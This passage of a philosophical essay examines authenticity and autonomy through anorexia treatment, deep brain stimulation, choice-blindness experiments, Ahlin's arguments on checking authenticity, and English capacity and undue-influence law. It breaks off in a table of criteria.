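According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catriona Mackenzie and Suzy Killmister both think that autonomy has separable dimensions and is not all or nothing. Mackenzie's three dimensions are self-determination, which requires freedom and opportunities; self-governance, which requires competence and authenticity; and self-authorization, which requires that a person hold herself accountable, have attitudes such as self-respect, and receive recognition from others. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* describes these seven conditions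 and adds that any assessment of how autonomous someone is should take account of the context. The dimensions also affect one another, according to the chapter *Relational autonomy*. For example, if Omar's colleagues laughed at him whenever he spoke up, he might stop believing that he was entitled to speak, and then lose the ability to do so.

Killmister's four dimensions of autonomy are self-definition, self-realisation, self-unification and self-constitution. Self-definition is roughly having commitments of one's own, and self-realisation is roughly carrying them out, which Ruth has trouble doing.

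These accounts describe Ruth and Omar better than the labels "autonomous" and "not autonomous" would. But Ruth's friend can't use them to decide what to do about the violin unless he also knows which dimension matters to a request like hers.

### Patients with anorexia nervosa

In some psychiatric cases, people doubt both whether a wish is theirs and whether they control it. People with anorexia nervosa, for example, restrict their food to lose weight, sometimes until they die, and many refuse treatment.

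For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia or had recently had it, from four treatment centres in southern England. The interviewer followed a list of topics but encouraged the women to talk freely about their experience. Only two had ever been under a formal compulsory treatment order, but 15 described losing some freedom of choice, for instance because doctors threatened them with an order.

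All 29 participants thought compulsory treatment was justified to save a life, and many were grateful in hindsight for treatment they had resisted. Most thought it would not lead to real recovery when the patient's life was not in danger. Many also described four problems that make it harder for people with anorexia to decide about treatment. They come to see the disorder as part of who they are, they lose control, their values change, and they find it difficult to think about the risks. Seeing the disorder as part of oneself bears on authenticity, while losing control bears on autonomy, and a patient may have either problem without the other.

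Tony Hope and other members of the team then studied how the women talked about their real selves. They apparently used the same interviews, so this is not independent evidence. The interviewer had not asked about authenticity or identity, but The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) reports that almost all the women spoke in terms of an authentic self. Many saw anorexia as separate from it, and some described a power struggle between the two. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* quotes one participant who drew the line less clearly, saying it was almost like having "two bits of you that are you all the time".

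Dutch patients' views varied even more. Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues (2021), in *Externalizing your eating disorder*, interviewed 14 young women at one centre. Some experienced anorexia as alien, some as another side of themselves and some as fused with who they were. One feared that without it she would lose a great part of herself. Another gradually went from thinking "I am my eating disorder" to thinking "I have an eating disorder". In another interview study, *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, a woman called Rosie recalled that "it was all of me", and some participants rejected the diagnosis because they did not think anything was wrong. These samples are small, but Bryant, Aouad and colleagues (2022), in *'In an otherwise limitless world, I was sure of my limit.'*, combined 53 studies with 1,557 participants and found identity and internal conflict among six main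 themes.

Patients may have learned some of this language in treatment. Therapists often encourage them to see anorexia as separate from themselves, which Voswinkel and colleagues call externalisation. Of the 29 English participants, 26 were inpatients, day patients or outpatients when the team interviewed them. A patient who says the real her wants to eat may be reporting a discovery, or she may have adopted a useful way of thinking. The Dutch patients found externalisation helpful, but it also made some feel that nobody took them seriously. One said her parents blamed the eating disorder for everything she said that they didn't like, including things she genuinely wanted.

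Whether a patient identifies with anorexia does not settle whether she is competent. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 adult women with anorexia, in which clinicians judged 46 to have full mental capacity and 24 to have diminished capacity. *Problems of Control*, however, notes that participants in Tan's studies had great difficulty eating and accepting treatment even when they wanted to. English courts have taken such loss of control into account. In *Re W*, the court found that a patient lacked capacity because her "addictive illness" created a compulsion to refuse treatment.

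Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, distinguish four ways in which anorexia can compromise autonomy. A patient may have problems with agency, such as being unable to do what she has decided to do. Anxiety may drive a decision for which she gives other reasons. Conflict between her anxiety and the evidence may make her preferences unstable, which may in turn leave her unsure who she is. Hope, Tan and colleagues think only some of these problems reduce her competence to decide about treatment.

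For the same reason, the team concluded in its 2011 study that inauthenticity alone cannot justify overriding a refusal. But it advised clinicians to follow the patient's views over time rather than simply accept the refusal. If her inner conflict persists, this suggests that she lacks capacity and may justify treating her in her best interest.

This use of authenticity, as a reason to examine competence more closely, seems sensible, but it is less helpful with a patient like Rosie, who may feel no conflict. *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* applies Frankfurt's hierarchy to medical choices, and a patient who wants to starve herself and wants that desire to prevail would satisfy it. Her doctors might say that valuing thinness above life is pathological, but *The ability to value* points out that clinicians would then be deciding which values are correct. They would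 have a stronger case if they could show that fear stopped her from weighing the risk of death at all.

A patient who decides to recover may be more like Omar. She eats because she has decided to, although each meal feels like giving up part of herself. It would be perverse for a clinic to turn her away because her decision was out of character.

### A change of taste under deep brain stimulation

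Medical treatment can also change what someone likes without the patient deciding to change it. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a battery-powered device sends current through them. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and two colleagues reported on a man they had treated this way for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had liked the Rolling Stones and the Beatles, but some months into the treatment he happened to hear Johnny Cash on the radio, and from then on he listened only to Cash. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

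His new taste didn't grow out of his earlier character, and it lasted only while the current was on. But if he could still choose what to play and knew what he enjoyed, a friend looking for a birthday present had good reason to buy him a Johnny Cash record. If he had wanted to throw out his Rolling Stones records, the friend might have suggested putting them in the attic instead, since he would want them again if the battery failed.

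Using stimulation to treat anorexia could alter much more important preferences. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* warns that candidates may have come to value thinness above life, or may be unable to choose recovery even if they want it. It recommends a standard test of competence followed by a thorough discussion of the patient's motives, hopes and expectations. A woman who consents may be choosing to care about different things afterwards. If she understands this and is able to decide, the fact that her future values won't fit her present character does not count against her consent. But if doctors imposed the treatment, her satisfaction with the result would not show that she had agreed to it.

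### A right, a claim and a piece of evidence

The right to decide seems to depend on being in control. People often act out of character, and if others could disregard every such decision, nobody could change without permission. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can test for authenticity. If no one can, it would be a poor basis for a legal right. In *The Openness of Self Constitution*, Erinakis treats authenticity and autonomy as different normative principles, with autonomy regulating which actions are permissible. In *AUTENTICITY vs. AUTONOMY*, Erinakis adds that authenticity may be irrelevant to autonomy or even conflict with it.

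Authenticity better supports a claim to have one's identity respected, and this claim can outlast competence. Hospital staff who feed a patient against her will can still ask which of her other wishes are really hers, instead of attributing them all to her disorder. Jaworska's patient with dementia has a similar claim when she can no longer make decisions but still cares about being close to her family.

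A preference may also be evidence of what is good for someone. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes that authentic preferences are exactly those whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better. On this view, a preference is authentic if it has no covert explanation, roughly one that works only while the person is unaware of it. If Nadia wanted to farm only because she didn't know that a land agent was paying her adviser, getting a farm would not make her life better. Her friends would then have a reason to worry about her, of the same kind that Carl's doctors had when they considered what was good for him, but this would not by itself take away her right to decide.

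Valdman holds that a preference deserves respect because it is autonomous, not because it is part of someone's identity. Valdman is willing to assume that a preference could be deep enough to help make someone the same person over time, but argues that this is irrelevant to whether the state should help satisfy it. A person can come to own money by accident, for example by inheriting it from an unknown relative, but a preference becomes her own only if she makes it so.

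Valdman compares Jim's preference for detective fiction over biographies with Mary's preference for a career in painting. Jim's preference has a suspect origin, doesn't fit the rest of his character and has no strong reasons behind it. Mary's has none of these faults. She plausibly has the stronger claim to help, but because her preference also fits her character better, the comparison can't show that authenticity adds nothing. Valdman has a stronger case against the narrower idea that others have reason to help satisfy a preference just because it is part of someone's identity. Rosie described her anorexia as "all of me", but that alone didn't give anyone a reason to help her starve.

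### Which should prevail

Patients with borderline personality disorder, who often have sudden self-destructive impulses, sometimes ask a hospital to detain them because they fear what they will do. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) compare them to Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. One argument for honouring such requests is that a patient's long-held desires are more authentic than her wishes in a crisis. Lundahl and colleagues still oppose compulsion, because these patients usually remain competent in a crisis and detention may do them more harm than good.

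The standard for locking someone up should be high. Ruth's friend can rely more freely on authenticity and her earlier request because he is only refusing to hand over a violin, not using force.

The theories rank authenticity and autonomy differently. For Frankfurt and Christman, authenticity is part of autonomy, so being in control is not enough to give a preference authority, although Omar probably meets their standard because he endorses his new frankness. On Sripada's account, Ruth's wish to play is more her own than Omar's request is his, but this doesn't settle what other people may do. Oshana would ask who has power over the person's life, and would not count Omar's discomfort against him. Valdman would have the state help with the autonomous preference, however central the other one is to the person's identity. For Hope and colleagues, whether doctors may override a refusal depends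 on the patient's competence. Mackenzie's approach has no fixed ranking, so competence could matter most when a patient refuses surgery, and authenticity when a carer plans the days of someone who can no longer decide.

Control should probably prevail when the question is whether to interfere with a person's choice, and authenticity should carry more weight when the question is whether to help with it. If Nadia competently decides to leave medicine after twenty years of devotion to it, the hospital has to accept her resignation, however unlike her it seems. But if she asks a friend for a large loan to buy a farm, the friend may reasonably want to wait and see whether the new life suits her.

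## Who has the last word, the person or an observer

Suppose Nadia's brother tells her, "You don't really want to farm. That adviser talked you into it." She replies that she does want to, that the adviser only helped her see it, and that it is her decision anyway. Nadia claims to know what she wants, to know why she wants it, and to have the right to decide. She could be right about one and wrong about another, but people often treat evidence against one as evidence against all three.

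### Making up one's mind

People normally believe each other about what they want. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of question about one's own mind. A theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", already has an answer, which the person has to discover. A person answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision. This differs from the explanation that we believe people only because they have the best view of their own minds, which would let an observer with enough evidence have the last word.

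Even a question about belief can be deliberative. If someone asks Nadia whether she thinks it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than searching her mind for a belief. Moran calls her answer an avowal. She can give it without evidence about herself because she makes up her mind by weighing the reasons for expecting rain, and she takes responsibility for the result.

Wanting often works the same way. When Nadia asks herself whether she wants to farm, she thinks about the winters, the money and her patients, and concludes that she does. Her brother may have noticed that she mentions farming only after seeing the adviser. That is evidence about her past behavior, but it doesn't compete with her answer, because she is deciding and he is predicting. McGeer similarly traces a person's authority about her own mind to her capacity to shape it, and concludes that others owe her deference to the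 extent that they treat her as a responsible agent. So it would be wrong for her brother to answer for her, even if he usually guessed correctly.

Moran doesn't think people can always answer in this way. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler relies only on his resolution, he ignores what he knows about himself, but if he merely predicts that he will gamble again, he evades the decision. An observer's evidence bears on the prediction that he will gamble again.

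Many wants aren't reached by reasoning. Nadia can't come to like olives by reviewing the case for them, and if caring about farming involves being upset when hail flattens the barley, saying that she cares doesn't make it true. *Elusive reasons* (2003) draws on social psychology to argue that a person can author her attitudes and still lack authority about what they are. Nadia might decide on farming after careful thought but still spend every free evening reading her medical journals. Moran's account is more convincing about decisions and commitments than about tastes and feelings.

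### Overruling someone's protest

In *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, Lee (2022) considers what observers should do when their theory implies that someone lacks autonomy but she insists she has it. In Lee's example, a contented housewife fails Stoljar's requirement because she never questions norms about femininity. She says this is the life she really wants, and detests the suggestion that she has merely internalised her oppression.

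Lee thinks dismissing her protest is a moral fault, because it treats her view of her own life as irrelevant. It is also an epistemic fault, because the observer is guessing at her motives without consulting her and may well guess wrong. Some sex workers have made the same complaint about feminists who assume that nobody freely chooses such work.

Lee's remedy is to ask people for their reasons before judging, and to be willing to revise the judgement. This borrows from Westlund's idea of answerability, but Lee uses it to find out about someone's autonomy and doesn't commit to it as a definition. For example, Lee discusses Faye Ginsburg's research on women who campaign against abortion. An observer might assume that these women have absorbed sexist norms uncritically, but Ginsburg describes women who at first felt ambivalent about pregnancy or resisted it, some because of an early commitment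 to feminism, and who later changed their minds. They also argued that legal abortion lets men escape their responsibilities. Someone who rejects that argument can still see that the women have thought about it.

Lee admits that dialogue has two limits. First, it favours articulate people. A patient called Betty refused a skin graft that might have saved her life, and seemed to find it unreasonable that her doctors wanted reasons. Westlund thinks Betty was in the grip of her own values and not governing herself. Lee is more reluctant to insist on dialogue, because vulnerable people are especially likely to find such questioning threatening. Second, fluent answers can hide oppression. A wife who cites scripture to explain why she obeys her husband may be just as deferential as one who has nothing to say.

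Lee also accepts that people can be wrong about themselves, and that it is uncontroversial to deny that a drunk person is autonomous. Lee therefore argues that the person should be heard and that anyone who denies her autonomy needs very good evidence, but not that she has the last word. The argument also relies on people's stated reasons being informative, which psychologists have questioned.

### Explaining one's own choices

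In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", before a word-association task. The pairs doubled the frequency of certain answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

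People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe what causes their responses. People rely on general theories about what usually causes such responses, and are right when the theory happens to fit. A man who says he is sad because his dog died is probably right, but his neighbour could have given the same explanation.

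These studies are about why people respond as they do, so they don't show that the shoppers were wrong about which stockings they preferred. An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson review, comes closer to testing whether people know what they want. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. They then reported that they had held the new opinions all along. Nadia could likewise say sincerely that she had always wanted to farm, even if she hadn't.

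The stocking study is an odd test, because there was no good reason to prefer any pair. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't tell us how often people are wrong in ordinary life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning and memory. A shopper might be aware of comparing the fabrics but unaware that the stockings' position had affected the comparison. Psychologists have long disagreed about this. *The debate over the validity of verbal reports* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon, who defend verbal reports, as typical of polarised positions on introspection.

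The objection is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help Nadia much, because her brother is making a claim about causes. She may remember every step of her deliberation without knowing how much the adviser influenced it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, caught people giving reasons that could not be the real ones. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of 354 such trials, and counting later signs of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Participants explained choices they had not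 made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones, and some praised features that only the substituted face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Later experiments used questions that matter more to people than which of two strangers is prettier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a park a questionnaire on moral issues. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements they had rated. Someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions on an issue noticed more often, but participants left even answers at the ends of the scale uncorrected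 about a third of the time.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the change lasts. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, a tablet moved two of each person's answers about Swedish policy to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of the moved answers. They rated the same policies again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of answers that were then on the opposite side from the person's original answer.

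| Type of answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

Half of the participants only read their answers back, while the others also explained them. Among people who accepted a false answer, the combined estimates imply that explaining it increased the average later shift from about 20 points to about 30 on a 100-point scale. After a week, the shifts had fallen to about 10 points without an explanation and 20 with one. This suggests that people partly persuaded themselves. However, longer explanations of accepted answers did not produce larger shifts, and when Strandberg and colleagues counted the corrected answers too, they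 found no reliable difference between the two groups.

Other results suggest limits. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that participants' preferences for faces changed, but the change had disappeared a week later. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in how people intended to vote. Its participants were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some trace of their original view seems to have remained.

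These experiments somewhat weaken the claim that people know what they want. People can give up a moderately held opinion when shown a false report of it. But the unaltered answers were mostly stable, and people were more likely to correct the tablet when they had been confident in their answer. It is also reasonable to trust a written record of what one said a few minutes ago. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the reversed attitudes were never real, since that would imply that half of Sweden has no articulated opinion on the most visible moral issues.

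Moran's account suggests another interpretation, that a participant who argues for the altered answer may be making up her mind again. If so, she is wrong about what she said earlier but not about what she thinks now. She keeps her authority about her present opinion even if she holds it because of a trick. If the adviser had begun each weekly talk with a slightly inaccurate summary of the last one, Nadia might have come to want something she would not otherwise have wanted, and still have been right that she wanted it.

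### Observers and the true self

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence does not show that her brother should have the last word, because it counts against observers too. Students who had not read the description of the crib predicted the same nonexistent effect that its readers reported. In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, and participants denied that the others had influenced them. Outsiders who heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would make no difference. Nisbett and Wilson were no better at predicting which influences would matter in their own studies.

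The experimenters knew more than the participants only because they had varied one thing at a time or kept the original answer. Nadia's brother has done neither. An honest record of the year of talks would be more useful than his impression of her.

Observers also tend to find their own values in other people, as liberals and conservatives did with the man who disapproved of acting on his attraction to men. Newman, Knobe and Bloom, who ran that study, also found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In 2018, De Freitas and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of human nature.

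These studies can't show that a particular observer is mistaken, because there is no independent measure of anyone's true self. They also mostly used short descriptions of strangers, whereas a brother has known his sister for decades. But when people read the same story and reach opposite conclusions that match their own politics, they are probably not learning much about the man in it. If Nadia's brother admires doctors, he may think she is a doctor deep down, while a friend who dreams of living in the countryside may think she is a farmer.

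Strohminger, Knobe and Newman concluded in a 2017 review that people see the true self as good, whether they are judging themselves or others. So when Nadia says that farming is "the real me", she may mean little more than that she admires farmers. The same caution applies to patients who say that their real self wants to recover. Still, each person's bias reflects their own values, and if someone's values have to influence the judgement of what Nadia's life should be, it is better that they are hers than her brother's.

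### What the experiments leave standing

The experiments cast the most doubt on people's claims to know why they want something. Nadia's account of how she came to want a farm is evidence, but it has no special authority over a good record of how it happened. Her statement that she wants one deserves more weight, especially if she says it firmly and repeats it on different days without reminders of her earlier answers.

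People largely keep their right to decide even when they don't know what caused their choices. Groll's patient Bob may refuse a feeding tube without proving that he knows what caused his refusal. Such ignorance is too common to justify taking that right away from anyone. The experiments do challenge the part of Mill's argument that relies on each adult being the best judge of his own good. But Mill's argument compares the person with other people, and the experiments give little reason to think that others would judge better. A person may still lack the capacity to make a particular decision, but lacking capacity involves more than explaining the decision wrongly.

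This also matters for Lee's proposal, because asking Nadia "Why do you want to farm?" invites her to build a case for farming, which may strengthen a wish she would otherwise have doubted. Her brother would do better to begin with a question that doesn't assume the answer, such as what she would like her life to be in five years, and ask for reasons after that.

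## Which criteria can be checked from outside

Nadia's brother might ask better questions and still be unsure whether the wish to farm is really hers. A hospital or a court would need a method that different people could apply to different cases and usually get right. Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, argues that nobody can develop such a method, and that authenticity should therefore play no part in deciding whether a patient's consent or refusal is valid.

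### Anna's refusal

Ahlin imagines Anna, a young professional ballet dancer who loves dancing more than anything else. She has moved across the country to attend the best schools and put her career before her relationships. Now she has a serious leg injury and may need an amputation unless she has a minor operation, which she refuses. She understands the risks and reasons well about them, no illness affects her judgement, and nobody is pressuring her. Her doctor finds the refusal out of character and wonders whether doctors should be able to override inauthentic decisions.

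Manne Sjöstrand and Niklas Juth had discussed this problem for psychiatric patients in 2014. They thought that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to it once she knows where it came from. But they pointed out that it is often hard to explain fully why someone has a desire, and even harder to check the explanation. They examined theories of authenticity one at a time, whereas Ahlin sorts them into three families, based on approval, origin and coherence, and argues that none gives Anna's doctor a test she could carry out.

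Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin make a desire's authenticity depend on whether the person approves of it. If this means whether Anna would approve of her desire knowing everything that had shaped it, her doctor has nothing to observe. If it means whether she actually approves, the doctor would have to establish that she had reached the right state of mind and was really endorsing the desire. Ahlin thinks this would require brain imaging that nobody has and a much better understanding of the psychology of endorsement.

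According to theories of origin, a desire's authenticity depends on how it arose. Jon Elster, for example, regards a desire as inauthentic if irrelevant causes shaped it without the person's knowledge. Ahlin accepts that observers could test this in principle, but they would have to find out when Anna formed the desire and whether she was in control at the time, perhaps by interviewing people who knew her then. Anna would also have to consent to the investigation.

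Under coherence theories, a desire is a person's own if it fits their other desires. Nobody could list all of Anna's desires, and leaving some out means deciding that they don't matter. Even a complete list would show only that her refusal and her career conflict, not which is inauthentic. If a woman comes out to her family as gay, her attraction to women may conflict with everything they knew about her, but that hardly makes it inauthentic.

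Ahlin puts Christman in the coherence family, but Christman's test belongs to all three families because it concerns a person's attitude to a trait in light of the trait's origin and her identity. Anyone who tried to apply it to Anna would face all three difficulties.

### Certainty and evidence

Ahlin's argument shows only that observers can't be certain; they may still have evidence. Suppose Anna refused the operation the day after her partner complained that dancing had ruined their life together, and was shaken when her doctor pointed this out. The doctor would then have some evidence about where the desire came from and whether Anna approves of it. Courts often rely on evidence no better than this to decide what a dead person intended.

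Ahlin could reply that scattered evidence doesn't amount to a reliable method. Testing a method's reliability means comparing its results with the right answers, and nobody has an independent way of knowing which desires are authentic. This problem is more serious, but it also applies to judgements of competence, and Ahlin doesn't object to doctors relying on those.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about what the evidence can justify. A suspicion that Anna's refusal is inauthentic is too weak a reason to operate on her against her will. It may be enough to justify milder steps, and Ahlin suggests checking again that she understands her situation, explaining it differently, or having another doctor confirm the information.

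Ahlin's argument covers only procedural theories, and he admits that he may have missed some. He also mentions that one could start with what observers can detect and build a theory of authenticity around it, but he compares this to putting the cart before the horse.

### A narrow class of medical cases

A year later, Ahlin was more optimistic in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* (2018), because signs that a desire is inauthentic are easier to observe than signs that it is authentic. On this approach, observers should treat a desire as authentic unless they have sufficient reason to believe the person would disapprove of it after informed and critical reflection.

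Ahlin uses a real case to work out what counts as sufficient reason. A 40-year-old man suddenly developed a sexual interest in children. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed a brain tumour, and when it came back, doctors found that the tumour had also returned. Ahlin assumes that we may call this desire inauthentic and looks for the reason. An alien cause isn't enough, because a tumour might cause a craving for sweets in someone already addicted to sugar. A break with the person's past isn't enough either, because healthy people sometimes discover desires they didn't know they had.

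Requiring both an alien cause and a break with the past explains the tumour case, but it gives the wrong answer about a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. At about 90, she went from being shy to joking and flirting with young men because an old syphilis infection had affected her brain. She enjoyed the change and didn't want doctors to reverse it.

Ahlin therefore restricts the kind of person that observers may judge in this way. The 2018 article limits such judgements to people who want to live by prevailing moral standards, and to desires that those standards strongly condemn. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* instead allows observers to judge a desire inauthentic only if the person has a medical condition that could lead her to make decisions that hurt herself or others. Even then, the judgement is justified only to the extent that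 the desire has an alien cause and departs from her practical identity. Anna's refusal would stand, because nobody knows what caused it.

The article applies this to Amy, a composite of patients from the English anorexia interviews, who refused treatment while she was ill. It counts anorexia as an alien cause. The evidence about her identity is mixed, since Amy says the illness made her meaner but is also a huge part of her life. The article concludes that calling her refusal inauthentic is justified only "to some limited extent". That seems a fair reading, but it wouldn't settle whether her doctors should treat her.

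The tumour case shows that observers can sometimes check a desire's origin by removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the desire goes too. The man who liked Johnny Cash only while his brain stimulator was running is another example. Observers cannot test Nadia's desire to farm this way, because they cannot remove a year of talks from her life.

The medical restriction also excludes her, because she isn't ill. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* (Ahlin Marceta 2020), by the same philosopher under a later surname, lists six problems that the theory can't solve. One concerns patients with borderline personality disorder, who may ask for forced medication and refuse it minutes later. Another is indoctrination and manipulation, which presumably aren't medical conditions. Ahlin Marceta concedes that the theory avoids the moral problem here. This is a large gap, because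 philosophers disagree most about influence by other people.

### Testing for capacity

English law mostly avoids these difficulties by testing something else. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, others must presume that an adult can make a decision unless someone shows that she can't do at least one of four things:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision
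2. retain that information
3. use or weigh it in making the decision
4. communicate the decision

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Whoever explains the decision must suit the explanation to the person, for example by using simple language. Lawyers call this a functional test because it concerns what the person can do, not her diagnosis or whether she chooses sensibly. Anna and Nadia would both pass. The assessor doesn't have to find out whether the wish fits the person's past or who gave her the idea.

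A functional test still depends on values, because someone has to decide which information is relevant. *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) concerned a man with autism and impaired cognition who wanted a sexual relationship. The Supreme Court held that he had to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must do so. The requirement is sensible, but the judges could not have discovered it by examining JB's mind. Freyenhagen adds that making people weigh all the relevant information before every decision would force everyone to live an examined life.

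Doctors often assess capacity with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a partly scripted interview that takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer describes the patient's disorder and the recommended treatment, with its risks and benefits. The interviewer then scores how well the patient understands this, appreciates that it applies to her, reasons about the options and expresses a choice. The tool has no pass mark, so the interviewer still has to judge whether the patient has capacity.

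Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, tested whether assessors reach the same judgement. Two interviewers separately saw 55 newly admitted patients at a London hospital, between one and seven days apart. Each used the tool together with an ordinary clinical interview. One judged that 24 patients lacked capacity and the other that 25 did, so if they had assigned these verdicts at random they would have agreed about 51 per cent of the time. They actually agreed on 91 per cent of the patients. The usual measure, kappa, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that assessors achieve:

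(0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.82

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, so this is a very good result for two separate interviews. When four senior clinicians read only the transcripts of one interviewer's sessions, the mean kappa among them and the interviewer was 0.60. It was 0.84 for the other interviewer's sessions, for which they also had a short summary of each patient's history, though practice may have helped. The interviewers agreed less well with the patients' own clinical teams (mean kappa 0.51).

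Assessors seem to do worse without a structured method. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024), five specialists, including a psychiatrist and an anaesthetist, used their own approaches to interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia. Their ratings varied greatly, but each specialist asked about a different medical scenario, which may explain part of the variation.

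A structured method can also miss patients who are incapable of consenting. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, studied 195 patients on a general medical ward. Among those who were not unconscious or severely impaired, a psychiatrist judged 14 incapable of consenting. A questionnaire identified only five of the 14, and experienced clinicians identified eight.

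Even high agreement doesn't show that assessors are right, since they may share the same mistakes. Cairns and colleagues say they can't test the accuracy of their assessments because no gold standard exists. They suspect the assessors were biased towards finding capacity in patients who accepted treatment. Assessors disagreed mainly about how much inconsistency in a patient's reasoning should count against her. Some thought a few glimpses of insight were enough, while others thought any significant fluctuation meant she lacked capacity.

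Owen (2013), comparing medical and psychiatric patients, also treats "use or weigh" as one of the harder abilities to define for testing. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* objects that the MacArthur tool mainly measures intellectual abilities and ignores the possibility that emotions help people decide well. The tool would be a poor way of finding out what someone cares about.

### Presumed undue influence

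Capacity tests can't detect a healthy person's dependence on someone else. English courts deal with part of this problem through the doctrine of undue influence, which lets them set aside gifts and contracts. If the person who wants to undo a transaction can't prove that the other party pressured her, a court may still presume undue influence. She has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that ordinary motives such as friendship or charity don't readily explain the transaction. The other party then has to show that she acted of her own free will, often with evidence that she had independent advice.

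The House of Lords set out the modern rules in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001). In some relationships, such as those between solicitor and client, doctor and patient, or religious adviser and follower, the court presumes that one person trusted the other. It does not presume this in marriage, so a wife has to prove that she trusted her husband with her financial affairs.

Miss Allcard, the claimant in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), had joined a religious sisterhood, taken a vow of poverty and given her property to the sisterhood's head. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. She later left and sued to recover what remained. One of the appeal judges found that nobody had deceived her or put any pressure on her beyond the vows and rules. The court still held that she could have had the gift set aside, and it didn't have to decide whether her devotion was authentic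 to reach that conclusion. Most of the judges, however, thought she had waited too long to claim.

If Nadia gave the adviser most of her savings, she might be able to use the same doctrine. Letters, bank records and the frequency of their meetings would show how much she relied on the adviser and what the adviser gained. The adviser would then have to explain the gift, which seems fair, since the adviser probably knows best how it came about. But if she only resigns from the hospital, there is no gift for the court to set aside.

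The doctrine also relies on a view of ordinary motives, so unusual generosity looks more suspicious than the conventional kind. This is less worrying than it would be in a test of capacity, because the giver is often the one who asks the court to undo the gift. In those cases the court isn't overriding what she wants now.

### Evidence for each criterion

The table applies the five positions to Nadia, with the hardest to check at the top. The order of the middle rows is approximate. Self-respect and social position are both substantive requirements, but they have separate rows because checking them requires very different evidence.

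| Criterion | Evidence that would bear on it | Who could get it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-alienation on hypothetical reflection | Her reactions over time to an honest account of how the wish arose | Someone with a good record of the talks and her trust | Taking one reaction as the result of any fair reflection |
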